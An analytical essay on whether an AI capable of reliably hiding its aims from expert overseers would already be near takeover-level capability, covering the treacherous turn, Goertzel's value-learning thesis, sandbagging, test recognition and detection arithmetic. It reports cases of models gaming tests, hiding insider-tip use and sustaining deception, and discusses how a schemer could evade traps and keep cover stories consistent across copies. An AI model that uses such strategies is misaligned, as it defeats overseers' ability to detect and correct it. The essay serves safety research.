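# Does skilled AI deception require near-takeover-level capability?

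## The claim and what it compares

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Developers look for misalignment by testing a system before release and monitoring it afterwards, and they try to correct what they find with further training. The people and automated tools that do this work are the system's overseers. A misaligned system that understood its situation might behave well for as long as the overseers were looking. Researchers call such conduct scheming: the system knowingly and covertly pursues an aim that its developers do not endorse. (The word has looser uses too; Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, finds its definition "pretty unclear".)

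Some people expect AI systems to reach a stage at which they can reliably hide their aims from experts but are still far too weak to seize power. Others doubt that this stage would last long, if it occurs at all, because they think a system needs nearly the same abilities to keep fooling experts as it needs to take over. The disagreement is about how much more capability a takeover requires than sustained deception, and it grew out of a scenario from 2014.

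### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the scenario in chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that also circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which AI spreads through ordinary life with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a military drone firing at innocent people. Investigators blame poor judgement by the controlling AI, and engineers build smarter systems, which do have fewer accidents. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and the statistics support them. Then a research group builds a general machine intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from the outside world. Its behaviour gets more reassuring as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out, and it turns on them.

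In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Its good record misleads researchers because a friendly AI and an unfriendly one both have reason to behave well in the sandbox. The LessWrong wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* gives the unfriendly AI's reasons. A weak agent gains more from trade than from force, and a friendly manner gives its programmers less cause to shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason applies once the agent can take what it wants and resist shutdown.

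An AI can hide its goals while behaving badly. Bostrom also imagined an AI that malfunctions on purpose in some reassuring way and accepts its own termination. The engineers who study the failure think they have learned something, so they trust their next design more, even though it has similar goals.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, broke the scenario into stages. At low intelligence the AI can do only simple things that people want anyway, so the difference between its values and theirs does not matter. At an intermediate level it grasps the difference, foresees that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own values, and discovers that it can successfully pretend to share theirs. At a high level it takes control and drops the pretence. The claim that concealment requires near-takeover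 ability is an attack on the intermediate stage, which it makes brief or removes altogether. (Baum and colleagues set the treacherous turn against a "sordid stumble", their name for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that a misaligned AI would give itself away before it learned to pretend.)

Even if an argument against that stage succeeded, part of Bostrom's worry would remain, because he did not say the treacherous turn requires a long pretence. In one of his examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. It pursues this goal openly, by giving helpful answers and earning money, until it is intelligent enough to realize that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it can already overpower everyone by then, it never needs to hide its intentions.

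### Two thresholds

Clumsy concealment is an attempt to hide aims or actions in a way that competent overseers usually detect. For example, a coding agent might delete a test that its program keeps failing and report that every test passes, but leave the deletion in the log, where a reviewer soon finds it.

Skilled concealment means reliably hiding aims or actions from expert overseers, over many checks and a long time. An example would be a model that works for a year as a laboratory's research assistant, spoils the experiments most likely to expose its aims, and passes every audit, including those in which specialists read its reasoning and probe its internal activity. This reliability requires a very low chance of detection on each check. A system with a 99% chance of passing each check has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them, if the checks are independent.

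An AI system has takeover-level capability if it could use the access it has to gain power that humans could not take back. For example, it might be able to copy itself onto computers in many countries and then gain enough control over power grids, weapons and officials that no government could remove it. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an edge large enough for complete world domination, which may be a somewhat higher bar.

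Let D be the level of capability at which skilled concealment begins, and T the level at which takeover becomes possible. What changes at D is how much overseers can learn from a clean record. Suppose they start with a probability *m* that a system is misaligned. An aligned system always passes their checks, and a misaligned one gets through all of them with probability *q*. After a clean record, the probability that the system is misaligned is

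*mq* / (*mq* + 1 − *m*).

With *m* at 20%, a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1% if *q* is 5%, but only to about 19% if *q* is 95%. D is the level at which *q* is close to 1 even when expert overseers run all their checks.

Beating a single test takes far less capability than this. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. As Xu recounts in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and "play dead" inside it. Selection had fitted them to pass this one test, without any plan or concept of Ofria on their part.

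The small game in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Trazzi, 2018) comes closer to Bostrom's story but still falls well short of D. An AI-controlled character, Link, earns a point for every heart it picks up while a Shopkeeper, who represents the overseer, watches. For the first 100 steps of an episode, Link has a bow that kills the Shopkeeper half the time, and it loses 10 points for each shot he survives. For the last 100 steps, Link has a bow that always kills. Once the Shopkeeper is dead, Link can use a machine to get hearts, but it loses 100 points if it tries this while he is alive. Killing him with the weak bow takes one failed shot on average, so Link loses about 10 points, far more than a heart is worth. With the strong bow, it loses almost none. After 2,000 episodes, Link behaved well while it had the weak bow and killed the Shopkeeper every time once it had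 the strong one.

That resembles a treacherous turn, but Trazzi pointed out that Link had neither modelled its supervisor nor concealed any intention. It had learned when attacking was worthwhile through many rounds of penalties. A commenter objected that in a real turn the AI must predict what it would gain by misbehaving before it does anything overt. Trazzi agreed, and added that the AI would then need some source of knowledge about how overseers behave and what they punish. Link never had what he calls the "conception of deception", the moment when an AI works out that it should act as people wish until they are no longer a threat. Carrying out that idea in front of experts would take more capability than having it.

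Many behaviors called deception have little to do with D. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, covers bluffing at poker, sycophancy (putting a user's approval ahead of accuracy) and sandbagging, in which a system underperforms on purpose to hide what it can do. A model can flatter its users without hiding any aim from its developers, while sandbagging in a safety test is a direct attempt to mislead the developers. *Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) treats the deception of developers as a separate risk category because it damages their ability to find and reduce every other risk. Such deception can happen during training, in evaluations, or under the controls that surround a working system, and skilled concealment has to succeed in whichever of these settings overseers check.

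With the thresholds in place, four orders are possible.

| Order | Systems that can hide but cannot take over | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| D far below T | Many, perhaps over several generations of models | Overseers could work for a long stretch alongside misaligned systems that they cannot identify and that cannot yet win |
| D just below T | Few | A system that hides well is one modest improvement away from being able to win |
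| D equal to T | None | The first system able to hide its aims reliably is also the first able to take over |
| D above T | None | Some systems could take over without being able to hide for long; overseers would probably see the misalignment, though perhaps too late to stop it |

Both thresholds depend on how well people guard against the AI, as well as on the AI itself. Baum and colleagues observe that an AI with little skill at deception could still succeed if people were not trying hard to notice, and that a skilled one could fail if they were. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be*, an essay that estimates when scheming might first appear, makes the same point about AI companies. A careful company monitors its models' written reasoning, internal activity and use of tools, and keeps facts about their training and deployment out of their training data.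 A model there would have to work out the overseers' methods for itself, whereas even weak models might get past the safeguards at a careless company.

T also depends on the environment and on the system's access. *Sketching out a minimum environment to demonstrate the Treacherous Turn* includes one contributor's remark that in a toy world, which is easier to control than the real one, a much less intelligent agent could already gain by attacking its controllers. Greater access lowers T too, since a system that already runs a country's infrastructure needs less ability to seize it than one that answers questions in a chat window.

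The gap is the range of capability in which a system has skilled concealment but not takeover-level capability. Better oversight narrows it by raising D, and tighter limits on access widen it by raising T. For example, a company could turn a narrow gap into a wide one, and be safer, by cutting its models off from the internet. Any statement about the size of the gap therefore needs to specify who the overseers are and what access the system has. The claim specifies expert overseers but is less definite about access.

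### The argument in premises

The weak form of the claim is that D lies only a little below T. The strong form is that D equals or exceeds T, which leaves no gap.

1. To conceal its aims from experts reliably, a system needs a high level of human modelling (predicting what people will notice, believe and do), of long-horizon planning, and of situational awareness (knowing what it is and how people train, test and watch it, and being able to use that knowledge).
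2. Those abilities, at that level, are nearly enough for takeover.
3. So few systems, or none, have skilled concealment without takeover-level capability.

The word "nearly" in premise 2 determines which form of the claim follows. If the abilities behind concealment fall slightly short of those needed for takeover, T is slightly above D and the argument supports only the weak form. The strong form requires those abilities to be sufficient for takeover. Premise 2 also requires more than the same kinds of ability being useful for both tasks. Planning helps a system deceive a team of auditors or defeat an army, but the two tasks may require very different levels of planning ability and quite different knowledge. Someone could also challenge premise 1 by arguing that experts are easier to fool than they think.

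Capability also doesn't fall on a single scale. AI systems are often excellent at one task and poor at a neighbouring one, so one system might reach D before T while another reaches T before D. An "empty gap" therefore has to mean that no AI anyone is likely to build has the abilities needed for concealment without also having those needed for takeover. This is a claim about which abilities tend to arrive together in practice. One system with the abilities for concealment but not for takeover would refute the strong form, while the weak form could survive a few such cases.

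A gap that is narrow in capability is not necessarily short in time. Larsen recommends stating forecasts as the time between named milestones, since vaguer labels such as "slow takeoff" bring in other assumptions. How long the gap lasts depends on the speed of progress. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally* measures capability by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It puts the historical pace at roughly three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) every two years, and says the pace might reach six orders a year once AI automates AI research. A gap of one order of magnitude would then last eight months at the historical pace and two months at the faster one. A much wider gap of six orders would last four years at the historical pace but only one year at the faster one. A narrow gap could also last a long time if developers stopped training stronger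 models partway across it. What matters for warning shots, which are visible and survivable failures, is the gap's length in time. According to *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, early arguments about AI risk often assumed that such failures would never come.

The claim is about what AI systems can do, not whether they would want to deceive their overseers. A system could pass both D and T without ever trying to hide anything. *Conditional on scheming arising naturally* gives a 44% chance that scheming never emerges naturally, even as models reach superhuman ability, though it describes the probabilities behind that figure as based on "vibes". It also argues that scheming would take hold at roughly the capability where it starts to succeed, near D, because developers who catch a scheming model can withdraw it, train the behaviour away, or show later models that scheming fails. This argument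 doesn't indicate how far above D the takeover threshold lies.

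## Whether faking good values is harder than having them

Premise 1 is that hiding aims from experts takes a great deal of ability. Ben Goertzel, who designs systems meant to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, intelligence as broad as a human's), made the earliest developed argument of this kind in a 2015 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Replying to Bostrom, he argued that a young AI would find it easier to acquire good values than to fake them.

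### The Value Learning Thesis

Goertzel drew on an argument by Richard Loosemore, another critic of Bostrom. Loosemore imagines an AI that stacks blocks, turns off lights and writes sonnets just as its programmer intends. When told to maximise human happiness, it proposes putting everyone on a dopamine drip, while acknowledging that the plan contradicts everything it knows about what the programmer meant. Loosemore asks why such an AI had not ignored intentions all along, for instance by writing a sonnet when told to move a block. He argues that a machine with that defect would fail early and often, and would be too incompetent to be dangerous. Goertzel admitted that he did not fully follow the reasoning. The argument does not cover an AI that understands its programmer perfectly and complies only because it benefits from doing so, since that AI would stack the blocks correctly every time.

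Goertzel's own proposal, the Value Learning Thesis, does bear on that kind of AI. It has three conditions:

- **Growth.** The system's general intelligence rises over some period from below human level to human level.
- **Teaching.** People teach it some variety of human values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, through its own dealings with them in real situations as well as in the abstract.
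- **Scarcity.** The system has little computing power beyond the minimum that its design needs to do what its teachers ask.

According to the thesis, a system that reaches human level under these conditions will very likely act in basic accordance with human values and judge human actions by them. This describes only behaviour, which a faker would match while under observation. Later in the post, Goertzel gives the stronger definition he needs, that an AGI is not "faking it" if it would be highly unlikely to depart wildly from human values even when it had a good opportunity to do so with no downside.

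His reason is that a learner with limited resources will find it much simpler to embody human values than to work out how to fake them. He supports this in three ways.

Human values are a complex web of judgements bound up with culture. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use this complexity to argue that an arbitrarily chosen AI would lack them. Goertzel adds that anything so complex is also hard to fake. But having these values and faking them convincingly both require detailed knowledge of them, so complexity makes both harder. A faker must also maintain a second set of aims and continually judge which set to act on, and Goertzel's argument depends on this extra work being difficult.

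He also appeals to the common observation that a web of lies quickly gets complicated. Counting the possible contradictions supports this, since 10 statements contain 45 pairs that could contradict each other and 100 statements contain 4,950. But the difficulty depends on how many lies the deceiver has to tell, and an AI that simply behaves well until it can win may need very few.

The last supporting argument is that people immersed in a foreign culture very often end up adopting it sincerely. But they already share their hosts' emotions and need for company, so the change is fairly small, whereas an AI might differ from humans much more to begin with.

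Goertzel illustrates the idea with mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when a person acts and when that person watches someone else act. A mind saves resources by reusing its own machinery to simulate other minds, and he thinks this works far better when the minds share values. He concedes that the thesis may be truer of some AI designs than others. Bostrom worried about systems that learn purely from reward and penalty, but Goertzel expected them to be too inefficient to learn human values with realistic resources.

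Goertzel made modest claims for the result. In the post, he calls his ideas vaguely stated and "only very weakly justified". In the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016), he grants that they are far from proven but rates them as more solid than the principles Bostrom relied on. When he applied the thesis to his own OpenCog design in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), he found support for "a limited version". He expected an OpenCog system to approximate its teachers' values without inconsistencies such as caring far more about a starving child nearby than about one on another continent.

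### The sordid stumble

The sordid stumble, which Baum and colleagues drew from Goertzel's remarks, is the prediction that a misaligned AI will give itself away before it can fake good values. To avoid this, the AI would have to learn that a behaviour is unwelcome, and learn to fake acceptable behaviour, before it had shown the unwelcome behaviour.

Michaël Trazzi and Stuart Armstrong (2019) argue against the prediction in *An Increasingly Manipulative Newsfeed*, after restating it as an account of how an AI develops. In this account, the AI at first knows nothing about human values or human beings, and it learns about both while people check its progress. At some point it may decide to lie about its values or abilities, but people see through its first lies at once because it is a beginner. Only a tiny fraction of possible policies amount to effective lying, so the AI would have to be very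 capable to find one, and extraordinarily capable to find one on its first attempt, before a failed attempt gave it away. It therefore either never tries to lie or gets caught when it does.

The thesis and the stumble support different conclusions about a system with a clean record. The thesis would mean that misaligned systems are rare to begin with, which lowers *m*, the overseers' starting probability of misalignment, while the stumble would mean that misaligned systems seldom get through the checks, which lowers *q*. Only the stumble bears on D, the capability level at which skilled concealment begins.

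Early exposure is valuable because a less intelligent AI is easier to contain. Baum and colleagues build this into a risk model that multiplies several probabilities, including the chance that containment fails. Someone undecided between Bostrom's view and Goertzel's can average the chance of failure under each. With hypothetical figures of 80% for Bostrom's view and 20% for Goertzel's, equal weights give 50%.

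### A newsfeed that grows more manipulative

Trazzi and Armstrong reply that a system can mislead people from its first day, without passing through a clumsy phase. They imagine a company that chooses the news for billions of people and is accused of manipulating them. The company promises unbiased stories and trains a system on readers' labels, "biased" or "unbiased". Because readers have biases of their own, a slanted story that suits them can earn a better label than a fair one. The training therefore rewards the appearance of fairness, even while the system is very simple.

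In slightly simplified notation, let *b*(*s*, *w*) be how biased a story *s* seems to a reader with beliefs *w*. The system picks stories to minimise the expected total of *b* across all readers over a planning period of, say, a month. Because today's stories change tomorrow's beliefs, the system can also reduce this total by changing what readers believe. A system that counted only today's labels would have to take readers' beliefs as it found them.

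The manipulation then develops in four steps:

1. By trial and error, the system finds stories that certain readers, perhaps those with strong political prejudices, rate as unbiased.
2. It detects that some stories push readers' beliefs strongly in one direction.
3. It generalises from this and learns to move whole types of reader towards beliefs that produce good labels.
4. With enough experience, it arrives at a general strategy that works on everyone.

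One early trick might be to place a single blatantly biased story among twenty others, so that the twenty look fair by comparison. The system would get one bad label and may get twenty good ones, and with billions of users it could easily find this trick by chance. Along the way, it never decides to start lying and never tells a crude lie that someone could catch.

The same pressure can hide abilities. In a second example, an AI secretly writes news stories until whistleblowers expose the practice. Readers are angry at having been tricked and give better feedback to articles that are obviously machine-made, so the AI learns to write worse.

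Trazzi and Armstrong conclude that there will be no moment of vulnerability at which humans can spot blatant lies. A single scenario cannot establish that, and in this one the readers' labels are the only check on the newsfeed system, with no independent reviewer looking at which stories go to whom. A commenter on the post proposed a test world with toy humans, in which developers could detect manipulation. The system would either manipulate the toy humans and get caught, or recognise the purpose of the test and hold back. Holding back would be a true treacherous turn, and it requires an understanding of overseers that the newsfeed system doesn't have. The expert overseers in the claim are much more like those developers than like the readers.

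Goertzel could also answer that readers' labels don't count as consistent and thorough teaching. This would defend the thesis but make its teaching condition hard to meet, because people's approval is so convenient to train on. His own provisional goals for OpenCog included how pleased humans *appear* to be with the system. He recognized part of the danger, which is that a system might pursue a crude approximation of such a goal, and that this approximation might mislead it into thinking no improvement was needed.

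The newsfeed example shows that a system with the wrong goal won't always expose itself by lying badly. It doesn't settle whether deliberately deceiving experts is hard.

According to a footnote to the post, it would be disastrous to restart and tweak the AI after every alarm until the alarm stopped sounding. Doing so would select for systems whose lies don't trigger that alarm, much as Ofria's filter selected for organisms that played dead. Through this selection, the overseers would supply some of the skill that an AI should lack according to the sordid stumble view.

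### How long a young AI stays exposed

The disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel can also be framed as one about how long an AI takes to learn to deceive. A young AI has to learn that a supervisor is watching, what the supervisor punishes, and that it would do better if the supervisor were absent or mistaken. Then it has to become good enough at deception to act on this. Goertzel's position depends on this process being slow and the misalignment showing while it lasts, whereas Bostrom's depends on the process being quick or leaving few visible signs.

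The way children learn to lie suggests that learning to deceive well is slow. They lie badly for years before they lie well, and their parents use those years to correct them, although a caught child may instead learn to lie better. But an AI need not go through the stages in that order, and it can go through some of them without acting. For example, it might think about its supervisor and work out which situations the supervisor cannot evaluate. Overseers would then see little of the learning, even if it took a long time.

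An AI may also have nothing to reveal, as in Bostrom's example of one that wants to please its sponsor. In a variant of that example, an AI that aims to maximise smiles sees no practical way to replace people with smiling machinery until it is far above human level. Until then it sincerely tries to make people happy, and may never have considered the alternative. No real AI examines every possible course of action, so it could dismiss this line of thought as unprofitable and return to it only when it had the power to act. That is one reply to the objection that a smart AI would at least suspect a better option existed, and so would already be pretending in a sense. If the AI misjudged its strength, its first hostile act might be a failed takeover attempt.

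### Small agents and language models

Experiments with small agents provide one test of the claim that faking good values is hard for a limited learner. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, revisited Trazzi's game with Link and the Shopkeeper. They found that the original agent had memorised an exact sequence of moves and failed badly if its starting position changed. They then randomised the layout and trained neural networks on it with rewards and penalties. None learned to serve the Shopkeeper and then turn on him. Once an agent had learned its honest job, collecting gems, it stopped exploring and kept to that job even when the stronger bow made betrayal more rewarding.

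The agents stayed honest because they explored too little to discover betrayal, so their honesty is weaker evidence for Goertzel's view than it first appears. The researchers then trained agents to betray, using eight copies of the game. The four without the strong bow rewarded only doing the job, and the four with it rewarded only killing the Shopkeeper and taking hearts from his machine. In test episodes where Link got the bow partway through, two agents trained along these lines cooperated first and attacked afterwards 88% and 75% of the time. A third, which had learned by imitating a scripted expert, did so 89% of the time. A small network can therefore represent the policy "cooperate until strong", and the hard part was discovering it unaided. However, the Shopkeeper asks no questions, so the agents never had to maintain a false story.

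Today's language models fit Goertzel's conditions poorly. A model uses the same large network to draft a shopping list as to draft a legal brief, so it has spare capacity on most requests. Its training also happens in a different order. It gets most of its general ability from predicting large amounts of text, and developers concentrate on training it to follow human norms only afterwards. The text includes moral philosophy, confessions, spy novels and papers on how to supervise AI, so by the time the training in norms starts, the model already has a detailed picture of what people approve of and many examples of how they deceive one another. *AI Awareness* (2025) credits current models with a rudimentary theory of mind (the ability to represent what others believe) and with using it to induce false beliefs. It also expects a cunning model to leave fewer clues than an old-fashioned scam,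 because the model can keep editing its own words. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the capacity to induce false beliefs grew with reasoning ability, though no training selected for it.

That order of learning makes good values easier to acquire as well as easier to fake, because the model already has the knowledge that both require. Goertzel's argument from complexity is therefore weak. The outcome depends on whether training ties the model's behaviour to the norms themselves or to some other aim that following them happens to serve. Knowing the norms does not determine which of these happens, since sociopaths have moral awareness too, as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out. One reason for pessimism, given in the LessWrong wiki entry on the treacherous turn, is that many tasks reward greater general capability, while relatively few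 reward having exactly a human's goals.

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton is more optimistic, for a different reason than Goertzel's. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, developers score each prediction independently, so the model gains nothing by doing worse on one word to do better on a later one. Wheaton infers that pretraining is unlikely to produce long-term goals, and a model without them has no reason to scheme. Developers later train models on long tasks, which this argument doesn't cover.

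Some researchers find the behaviour of current models reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Goertzel would predict well-behaved models, but overseers would see the same good behaviour if skilled concealment had already begun.

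Clumsy lies are better evidence on D. In a forum dispute titled *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil by prompting*, one participant complains of models that disable tests and claim success when they have obviously failed, while another says that models rarely lie to them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming, describes an experiment in which a model managed a stock portfolio and had an insider tip. When its manager asked for a report, the model sometimes hid that it had used the tip, after writing out its plan to do so in its reasoning. These models could lie before they could lie well. The sordid stumble predicts this, but it doesn't predict how much more ability they would need to lie well.

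### What the thesis implies for the two thresholds

If faking good values is much harder than having them, that raises D, but by an unknown amount, because the thesis compares the two tasks without giving the level of ability either requires. If having good values takes little ability, faking them could take several times as much and still be within reach of a moderately capable system. The thesis also applies only up to human level and only when computing power is scarce, so it doesn't cover a system with computing power to spare.

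The thesis has no implications for T, the takeover threshold, because the effort of keeping lies consistent doesn't measure what it takes to seize a power grid or defeat an army. Baum and colleagues, however, observe that nearly every human holds acceptable values and almost none could take over the world. Even Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan could have been killed by one suicidal bodyguard. They infer that giving an AI good values is probably easier than building one that can take over, though they caution that AI minds may differ greatly from human ones.

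Both comparisons treat having good values as the easier task, so neither shows how hard faking them is relative to takeover. If having good values takes 1 unit of ability and faking them takes 3, takeover might take 2, 4 or 40. Under Goertzel's argument, the range of ability in which an AI could fake good values but not take over could therefore be empty, narrow or enormous.

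## What reliable concealment from experts demands

Goertzel's argument left open how much ability it takes to fake good values. Under premise 1, it takes a very high level. Lists of the abilities involved largely agree. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, lists situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind. *AI Deception* adds self-knowledge, long-term planning, persuasion and tool use. These lists cover what a system needs for any strategic deception, which some models have already carried out, but not how much of each ability it would need to deceive experts a thousand times in a row. One rough way to estimate that is to take away one ability at a time and ask how overseers would then catch the system.

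### Knowing what overseers will check

A system that cannot predict what its overseers believe will hide the wrong things. For example, it might falsify a result that nobody was going to read but leave evidence of its motive in a log its overseers check daily.

Human liars rehearse for interviews, but rehearsal only helps with questions they foresee. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* explains that when an unexpected question comes, honest people can answer from memory, while liars have to invent an answer on the spot.

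An interviewer who asks unexpected questions still has to notice signs of lying in the answers. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had ten doctoral students question 60 people who had run an errand across a university campus and 60 who only pretended to have run it. The interviewers judged who was lying no better than chance, even when they asked unexpected questions. Other people who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when these included such questions. Across 206 earlier studies, people told lies from truth only 54% of the time.

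Overseers of AI are more like the transcript readers. They have a complete record, which they can search with software now and again next year with better software. To avoid detection, a system would have to predict what they could infer from everything it has ever written. Ordinary social skill might be enough to mislead one evaluator in one conversation, but misleading people who keep the whole record seems to require something closer to a specialist's knowledge of AI oversight, including methods the company has never published.

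### Telling a test from real use

A schemer that cannot recognise tests has to behave well everywhere or risk acting on a trap, a staged opportunity to misbehave. How well it must recognise traps depends on how common they are. Suppose a system spots 99% of traps and never mistakes a real opportunity for one. If half of the opportunities it meets are traps, about 1% of those it acts on will be traps. If 99% are traps, about half of those it acts on will be. To get that share back down to 1%, it could miss only about one trap in 10,000.

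Overseers have a lot of control over the ratio of staged to real chances to steal a model's weights, because they can stage thousands and real ones are rare. They also have some control over how realistic the staged ones look. Models recognise ordinary tests very easily, but in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) built tests from real users' conversations, and a model classified these as tests at a rate much closer to its rate for real traffic.

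Recognising a test when asked is also different from wondering, unprompted, whether one is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures only the ability to recognise tests and treats the tendency to use it as a separate problem. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that awareness of evaluation may be a collection of partly related phenomena. A schemer needs all of them, because it has to ask itself during a task whether it is being tested, answer correctly, and act on the answer without revealing that it asked.

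### Keeping a story straight over time and across copies

People who lie in repeated interviews usually try to give the same answers as before. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes interviews designed to make this difficult. The interviewers asked focused questions, some about minor details, told participants to answer without delay, left a longer gap between interviews, and gave no warning of the second one. The liars became less consistent and more evasive than the truth-tellers.

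A language model without memory between conversations is always in a similar position. It has no record of its earlier lie, so it has to arrive at the same one afresh. Unlike detectives, overseers can also put the same question to a thousand fresh copies, none of which has access to the others' answers.

Human accomplices cope with separate questioning by planning. In *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) reviewed 20 studies and report that lying groups prepare joint alibis and keep them simple and vague, so their statements are often as consistent as those of honest groups. However, in an experiment that Parkhouse and Ormerod describe, pairs of people either told the truth or lied about having had lunch together, and the lying pairs contradicted each other more than the honest pairs only when asked about details of place and time, such as where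 they had sat relative to the front door.

Copies of a model have an advantage over other accomplices because they share the same weights. *AI Deception* raises the possibility that identical models could coordinate by predicting one another. In *Why focus on schemers in particular?* and other parts of his report on scheming, the philosopher Carlsmith thinks models trained in similar ways may want similar things, which he counts among the more worrying reasons they might cover for each other without striking a deal. Shared weights help most when copies follow a policy, such as "say whatever an honest model would say", and less when they have to make up details. If two copies each invent a reason why an experiment failed, they may well give different reasons because their outputs vary by chance. A group of copies is therefore least likely to be caught if they tell the truth about everything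 except their aim.

Evidence from earlier models suggests that consistency gets harder as tasks get longer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into bias (the same mistake every time) and variance (different mistakes on different attempts). Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones variance's share stayed level or rose with size. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks were exams, coding problems and safety questionnaires, and a model can make random mistakes in chemistry without ever mentioning its goals.

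There is less direct evidence on cover stories. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o1 model kept up its deception in 85% of follow-up questions. If each answer were independent, o1 would have about a 20% chance of keeping up the deception through ten follow-ups. Sticking to one simple policy may take little planning, but sustaining a false account of particular events for months would take far more consistency than o1 showed.

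### Predicting its own behaviour

Before it acts, a scheming AI has to judge whether its sabotage will work. It also has to predict whether one of its copies, given a strange prompt or far into a very long task, will write something the others would not.

A model that sandbags, or underperforms on purpose, can miss its target score if it misjudges its own abilities. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks, believes it can solve 80, and wants a harmless-looking score of 40. It honestly attempts 40 of the tasks it thinks it can solve and deliberately fails the rest. A quarter of the honest attempts also fail, so it scores about 30, which may be low enough to look odd. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about coding tasks, and they expect that overseers could probably detect the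 resulting undershoot.

Models could also accept or decline a series of contracts that each paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose fairly rationally given their own estimates of success, so most of their losses came from errors in those estimates. Some models, notably Claude Sonnet models, became more selective after failing. A scheming AI has less chance to learn this way, because its first failure may expose it.

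In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, then measured how often they did. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 1 would be perfect. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Frontier models understood AI assistants better than smaller models did, but were no better at identifying their own tendencies. On this evidence, a scheming AI trying to predict where its copies might slip up would know less than its overseers, who can run the copies and measure how often they do.

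Some language models have shown self-knowledge. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow sets of trivia or code. Asked to rate their own misalignment, the trivia models averaged 0.90 and the code models 0.39, against 0.04 for the original models, and the ratings tracked how harmful their outputs were. These models disclosed their misalignment when asked, whereas a schemer would need to have the same self-knowledge and conceal it.

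Reliably concealing deception from experts does not appear to require superhuman ability. A scheming AI only needs to be well calibrated about the few acts that could expose it, not to foresee everything it will do.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Weakness in any of these abilities shows up as lapses: a contradiction, a sentence of incriminating reasoning, a theft attempted inside a trap. Let *a* be the probability of a lapse on each check and *c* the probability that overseers notice a lapse when one happens. The system then survives a single check with probability 1 − *ac*. If the checks are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them, which is the *q* in the earlier formula for what a clean record is worth, is

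*q* = (1 − *ac*)ⁿ.

The last column of this table applies that formula to overseers who start with a 20% probability that the system is misaligned.

| Lapse on each check (*a*) | Overseers notice a lapse (*c*) | Chance of surviving 1,000 checks (*q*) | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.07% | 100% | 50% | 11% |
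| 0.005% | 100% | 95% | 19% |

If overseers catch every lapse, a system can lapse in only about one check in 1,400 to have an even chance of going undetected, and about one in 20,000 to have a 95% chance. These figures are the best support for premise 1. However, the chance depends only on the product of *a* and *c*, so overseers who miss nine lapses in ten help the system as much as lapsing a tenth as often would.

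Reliability that high takes a lot of capability, though nobody knows how much. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a given success rate. Tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half of the time. The data don't extend to higher rates, but concealment over 1,000 checks requires more than 99.9% reliability on each. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* compares two curves that fit the measurements about equally well and notes that, even at 99% reliability, they differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task a model can do.

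The result is much weaker if the checks are correlated. If the 1,000 checks are ten kinds of question asked 100 times each, and every repetition probes the same possible flaw, the system effectively faces ten checks. With a 1% lapse rate and overseers who miss nothing, its chance of escaping detection rises from 0.004% to about 90%.

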